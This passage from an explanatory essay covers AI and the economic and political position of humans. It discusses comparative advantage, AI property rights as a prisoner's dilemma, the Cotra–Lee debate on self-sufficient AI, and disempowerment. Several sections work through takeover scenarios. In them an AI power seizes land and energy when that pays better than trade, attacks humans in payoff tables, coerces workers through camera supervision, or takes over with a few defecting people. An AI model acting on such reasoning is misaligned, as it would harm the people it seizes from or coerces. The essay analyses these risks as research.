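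where *Q* is the world's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everybody's work, and *A* is now the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power that hiring a person saves. This wage does not fall to zero, but it stops growing, while *Q* and the income of whoever owns the computers continue to grow.

Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power of human brains and *Q* is that of computers, so it shrinks towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Taking the higher figure for 8 billion people gives an *H* of 8 × 10²⁷. He uses an estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. They would have to become roughly a billion times as powerful, reaching 10³⁰, before labour's share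 fell below 1%. The decline would be much faster if AI could do people's jobs with less computing power than a brain uses, as it already does in arithmetic.

In the model, total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy has to pay workers as a group at least that much. But the zone would need farmland and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails when such resources are scarce, because the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, since people own the land as well as their labour. This agrees with the calculation from Barnett's model, where rents soared, though both results assume that people keep what they own.

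*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks take far more computing power to automate than mental ones. Labour can then keep a share of income for a long time, but it keeps one permanently only if some tasks are impossible to automate or computing power stops growing. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise as automation spreads, because people become scarce in the remaining tasks, then fall steeply as automation nears completion. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

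### When taking the land beats trading

People who own land and energy could live well even if their work were worth almost nothing. But an AI power might gain more by taking these resources than by trading for them. If the person in the first example has a million joules a day, enough to make 100 cat videos, the AI saves 1,000 joules a day by trading two hamburgers for each video. Seizing the energy would give it a million joules a day. If the only consequence of a failed attempt were the end of the trade, the AI would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

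*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts the figure at one in fifty thousand, which is right only if the AI would lose no more than a single video by failing. It argues more broadly that trade between countries is a misleading comparison, because war damages the people and infrastructure that make up much of a country's value, and because few countries are better than their neighbours at everything.

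The same problem arises with land. Suppose a plot feeds people whose work is worth 10 a year to an AI power after it has paid them, while solar panels and machines on the plot would yield 100. As long as the people's title to the land holds, both sides gain by trading. If the AI power took the land, it would gain 100 but lose the 10 from their work, so seizure pays if it costs less than 90 a year. When one state conquers another, what it seizes usually loses some value, but here the land would become more productive once its owners were gone.

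The owners could offer the AI power something better than their labour. If they leased out the plot for 60 a year and bought food elsewhere, the AI power would keep 40, four times what it gained from their work. Seizure would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than the rent of 60. But the cost of seizure also limits how much rent they can charge. If the AI power could take the land for 5 a year, it would have no reason to pay more than 5, which might not buy enough food.

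Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, has made this argument using the examples of horses and conquered peoples. Comparative advantage did not save horses from slaughter when cars arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that by 1960 the United States had 85% fewer horses than at its peak. Comparative advantage also did not guarantee that Europeans would gain most by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

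The same essay gives a more precise reason. In the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo popularized, both countries gain from trade compared with being left alone, so each must be free to refuse trade and able to support itself. Horses and conquered peoples never had that choice. Europeans gained from trade with Native Americans, but they could gain more by taking their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a conqueror who values people's labour might force them to work instead of paying them. Useful people might then survive without being free.

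### Giving AI systems property rights

One proposal is to make peace more valuable to AI systems by giving them legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under today's law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists the humans' result first.

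| | AI refrains | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans refrain | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Humans attack | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI refrains, humans get 6 by attacking and 5 by refraining. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 by refraining. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving AI systems only a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would achieve little. Contracts and property allow a long series of small trades, which a war would end.

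Suppose these future trades add 3 to each side's payoff if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 8, more than the 6 from a surprise attack, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side must also trust the other not to attack. Legal rights alone might not create that trust, though a record of successful trades could help.

The proposal works less well if human labour is worth little. Humans might still gain 20 from trading with an AI that can cure their diseases, while the AI gains only 0.5. Peace is then worth 5.5 to the AI, less than the 6 it gets by attacking. Humans who understand this will expect an attack and strike first, however much they would have gained from trade. The danger may start before labour loses its value, because an AI that expects trade to become worthless has less to lose by fighting now. Copeland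 made a similar argument about states that expect trade to end.

Making an attack less rewarding for the AI could keep the peace even if trade could not. If the AI's payoff from attacking peaceful humans were 1 lower, it would get 5 by attacking and 5.5 by refraining. Humans might achieve this with better defences, or other AI systems might punish the attacker.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own the computing power they run on and their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). It predicts that they would value this ownership as protection against one another as well as against humans. If seizing human property made every AI's property less secure, AI systems would have a reason to prevent it, even if human work were worthless to them.

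But AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting human property. European settlers had courts and land titles among themselves while they took Native American land. Humans would be safer if the same records, courts and contracts protected everyone's property, because it would then be hard to remove protection from one group.

Property rights for AI could also make it harder for people to live on low wages. Smith and Tabarrok both assume that people own the AI systems and receive their profits. An AI that owned itself could keep its earnings and bid against people for land. These rights would then weaken one reason for war but take away income that people might need.

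### What the dispute depends on

Smith and Tabarrok ask what human work would be worth if people's property were safe, while Yudkowsky asks why that property would be safe. Both sides could be right, because people might have valuable skills and still lose their land.

The main disagreement about wages is over how scarce computing power will be. If chips and power stations remain hard to build, AI will be expensive and people can charge well for doing work in its place. If computing power grows quickly, wages could fall towards the low cost of running an AI, unless new technology or demand for human service offsets this.

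Survival depends more on secure property than on wages. Landowners could live on rising rents even if nobody wanted their labour. Most people own little or no land, so they would depend on governments to tax the owners of land and computers and share out the money. A government could do this only if it could make AI powers pay the tax.

Property is therefore only as secure as the force that protects it. A company that needs a state's courts, police and electricity cannot easily take its citizens' land, but an AI power that controlled the police and the power stations could, and in the land example it would gain almost 90 a year.

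## What AI systems still need from people, and for how long

No AI system could yet take over the police and the power stations and keep them running without people. AI runs on chips in data centres, and people build those centres, generate the electricity and replace parts that fail. Others mine the quartz and metals, make the chips and ship them between countries. How much protection people get from AI's need for their work depends on how long that need lasts and whether an AI power could force them to do the work.

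### What people still do for AI in late 2026

Any major industry, including chipmaking and electricity, would produce nothing if everyone in it stopped work today, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee published in Asterisk magazine, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only 1% of humanity, although those workers rely on farmers, doctors and teachers.

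AI research is closer to running without people. AI agents now often complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Research also takes judgement about what to try next, which is harder to check. Cotra thought in 2026, though she was unsure, that agents doing all AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected them to make some progress alone within a couple of years. About two years after that, she forecast, losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people would, and by around 2031 people would only get in the way.

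People also supply legal ownership and permission. A company owns the chips and signs the electricity contract, and officials decide whether it may build a power station. A legislature could end this dependence without any new technology by giving AI systems the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

Physical work will probably be harder to automate than research. The most general substitute for a manual worker would be a humanoid robot, which could use tools and buildings designed for people. Fortune (2026) reported that companies shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, while TechNode (2026) counted about 19,100. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was more than 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

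Few of these robots do a worker's job. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids customers installed in 2025 actually work. Agility Robotics, an American maker with a long commercial record, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Even ambitious plans are small. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

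### When AI could do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence: self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines, factories and energy to maintain and copy themselves without human work. Such systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Their robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house the chips.

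AI that merely had the ability to do all this would not qualify. If people were still running the power stations by hand when they died, the AIs might lose electricity before building enough robots to take over.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

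Lee expects delays because a working prototype is a long way from a cheap, reliable product. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots work well at an American university and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. He also doubts that robot hands are close to matching human ones, which have a great many touch sensors. A human body can work for decades and heals when injured, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a humanoid with every human ability, Lee thinks producing the 100 million to a billion needed would take another 10 to 20 years.

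Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful. She also thinks AI systems much more intelligent than people might skip humanoid robots and invent something else, such as tiny machines that copy themselves like bacteria. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

Production is growing fast enough to make Cotra's dates conceivable. If companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint projects, and then double their output every year, the total would pass 10 million in 2033, 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040, ignoring robots that wear out. Fortune carried a similar forecast of more than a million a year by the early 2030s. TechNode's projection of 500,000 in 2030 implies growth of about 70% a year, which would delay the 100 millionth robot until 2039. But even a large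 number of robots would not be enough if they broke down every week, and reliability is Lee's main worry.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten skills of TSMC's engineers. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what those workers do, because it would be profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

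Lee was not sure how profitable it would be to replace a chip plant's staff with AI, since this would save their wages but might not make the plant run any faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, which is difficult because trained people are scarce. TSMC's slow start in Arizona supports both of them, since it shows how hard it is to move the staff's knowledge and how much a company could gain by putting that knowledge into software.

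The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Lee points out that somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, or up a particular telephone pole, to do the 1% of the job that a machine can't. Specialized machines with a human helper are often cheaper than humanoids. This is consistent with current production in China, which according to MERICS made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than forty times its output of humanoids. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered tasks eventually.

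Lee would change his mind if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands were still poor. Cotra would forecast a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many people are still needed to produce AI. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which favours Cotra's view, but shipments of robots that entertain visitors are weak evidence about when robots could repair a power station.

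People's protection could end well before AI is self-sufficient. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by instructing people through earpieces and watching through cameras on their heads, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people. Cotra warns that if the number ever fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over might need only a few people who had changed sides, willingly or under coercion.

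### Which needs might last

An AI system with its own aims would most directly need people's physical skill, and it could get that by force. Planters in the American South could not grow cotton without enslaved workers, so they pursued those who escaped. Skilled workers have usually been harder to coerce. Brooks argued that a conqueror cannot easily tell an idle engineer from one who is thinking. But if AI did the thinking and people only carried out its instructions, it could use a camera to see at once who had stopped working. As AI learns the tacit parts of a job, the remaining human work becomes easier to supervise and therefore easier to compel.

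Human data may lose its protective value sooner. Developers train AI on what people have written and, increasingly, on recordings of physical tasks. "Data production" was one of the main uses of humanoids in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Once a company has a recording, it can keep making copies without the person who made the original. A technician who lets an AI company film repairs is like Hirschman's small exporter, whose every shipment can make the buyer less dependent. AI systems would still need new data about people to predict or please them, but they could collect much of it through surveillance.

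Companies also need customers. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that people can buy things mainly because they do useful work. A company gains nothing by giving people $100 to spend on its products, since it also has to make the products. Without wages, consumer demand would depend on people's property or on government payments. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that much of the economy could eventually do without ordinary consumers. Companies could sell energy, land, computing power and robots to one another, to governments and to a few very rich people with projects such as settling Mars.

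Legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a government has the right to rule, is harder to replace. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced. Rulers need legitimacy most when their soldiers and police are human, because humans can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A ruler with reliable military robots would depend on it much less, though foreign governments might still care about it. Force can't produce sincere support, but AI-generated persuasion might produce something close enough.

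Some goods are valuable because a person made them. People may always prefer a human singer or teacher, and a robot by definition can't supply the human part. But the buyers are mostly other people, so this demand also disappears if they have no money. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but doubt that anyone powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. If the only remaining buyers were the rich owners of AI companies, a few thousand performers and craftspeople could satisfy them. An AI system with its own aims would care who sang a song only if those aims included human company or human art.

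### Why states might stop needing citizens

Governments and companies that rely on AI would still have human leaders, at least at first, and those leaders may care about their relatives, their reputation or their fellow citizens. But the leaders could stop needing most people long before AI was self-sufficient. A state could keep the engineers and technicians who maintain its AI and neglect everyone else.

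Drago and Laine call this danger the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that often affects countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by income tax earns more when its people are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, while one funded by oil needs only enough people to get the oil to port. If AI companies provided most tax revenue, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves. This could be worse than the oil version, because AI would not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs.

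They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But their figures also show how this measure can mislead. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live in extreme poverty. Resource income lets a government neglect its citizens, but whether it does depends heavily on who controls the government.

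Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Strong institutions may therefore protect people whose work a government no longer needs, as long as those institutions were in place before the need ended.

Dictatorships with comparable resource income also differ in how their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from oil and gas, but between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared a revolt. By this account, Omanis were safer because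 they could threaten the regime, even though it did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, which could detect and crush an uprising early.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone tries to seize power. They argue that people influence governments and markets by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can work without them. As AI replaces people in offices, courts and the army, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, and voting and buying become less effective too.

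Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the policies. Citizens could be richer and safer from crime than before, yet unable to understand or change what their government did. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could not afford food or energy because AI businesses outbid them, as in Barnett's model.

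Redistribution could make people more dependent on the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to eat, but they rely on the government's payments when it no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens.

### Whether ownership, votes and law could last longer

People already have rights that do not depend on their usefulness. Shareholders receive dividends from companies they have never worked for, and governments pay pensions to retired people. Pensioners keep their income partly because they vote in large numbers, and partly because younger people expect to need pensions themselves.

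This shows that a person can keep their rights after they stop working, but not that people could keep them if everyone stopped. The judges who protect shareholders, and the police who would have to enforce a cut in pensions, have savings and elderly parents of their own. If AI did their jobs, property and voting rights would depend on how that AI behaved and who could change its instructions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would resist losing their influence. Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or political power may form movements, elect different governments or fight, and they may do so before the technology arrives.

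This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. People would resist while strikes still hurt and governments still needed soldiers, and they could use that bargaining power to secure shares in AI companies or limits on automated policing. But Jedlička does not show that such a movement would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so resistance would probably get harder each year.

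### Rivalry between AI powers

Several AI powers might compete for people's support, as technology companies now compete for engineers with high salaries and free meals. Or they might find it easier to stop a rival from having those people. Their choice would depend on how useful the people were to each side.

Suppose a group of technicians is worth 5 to one AI power, and a rival counts that benefit as a loss of 5 to itself. The rival could win them over at a cost of 3, or destroy the plant where they work at a cost of 1.

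- If they would also be worth 5 to the rival, it would try to win them over, because it would end up 2 ahead instead of 5 behind.
- If its own machines were so different that it could not use their skills, it would lose 3 by recruiting them but only 1 by destroying the plant, so it would destroy the plant.
- If they were worth only 0.5 to the power that had them and nothing to the rival, the rival would leave them alone.

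People are in most danger when one side needs them far more than the other does, because the other side can then hurt its rival by harming them. Sweden faced some of this danger in 1940, when Britain considered wrecking the Swedish mines that supplied Germany. People whom nobody needs are safe from this motive, but an AI power might still want their land.

When two sides compete for the same people, those people gain pay and freedom only if they can leave, and the side that has them may prefer to lock them in. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because it was losing skilled workers to West Germany, which welcomed them.

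Rivalry would also shorten the time during which people are worth competing over. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep relying on people for defence and administration to fall behind those that automate. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund an income for everyone might lose ground to one that let them reinvest the money.

Military competition has sometimes spread power more widely. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and rulers who needed large armies had to share more power. AI would spread power as iron did only if ordinary people using it added a good deal to their country's strength. If a few companies with enough chips could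 do as well without those people, AI's effect would be closer to that of bronze.
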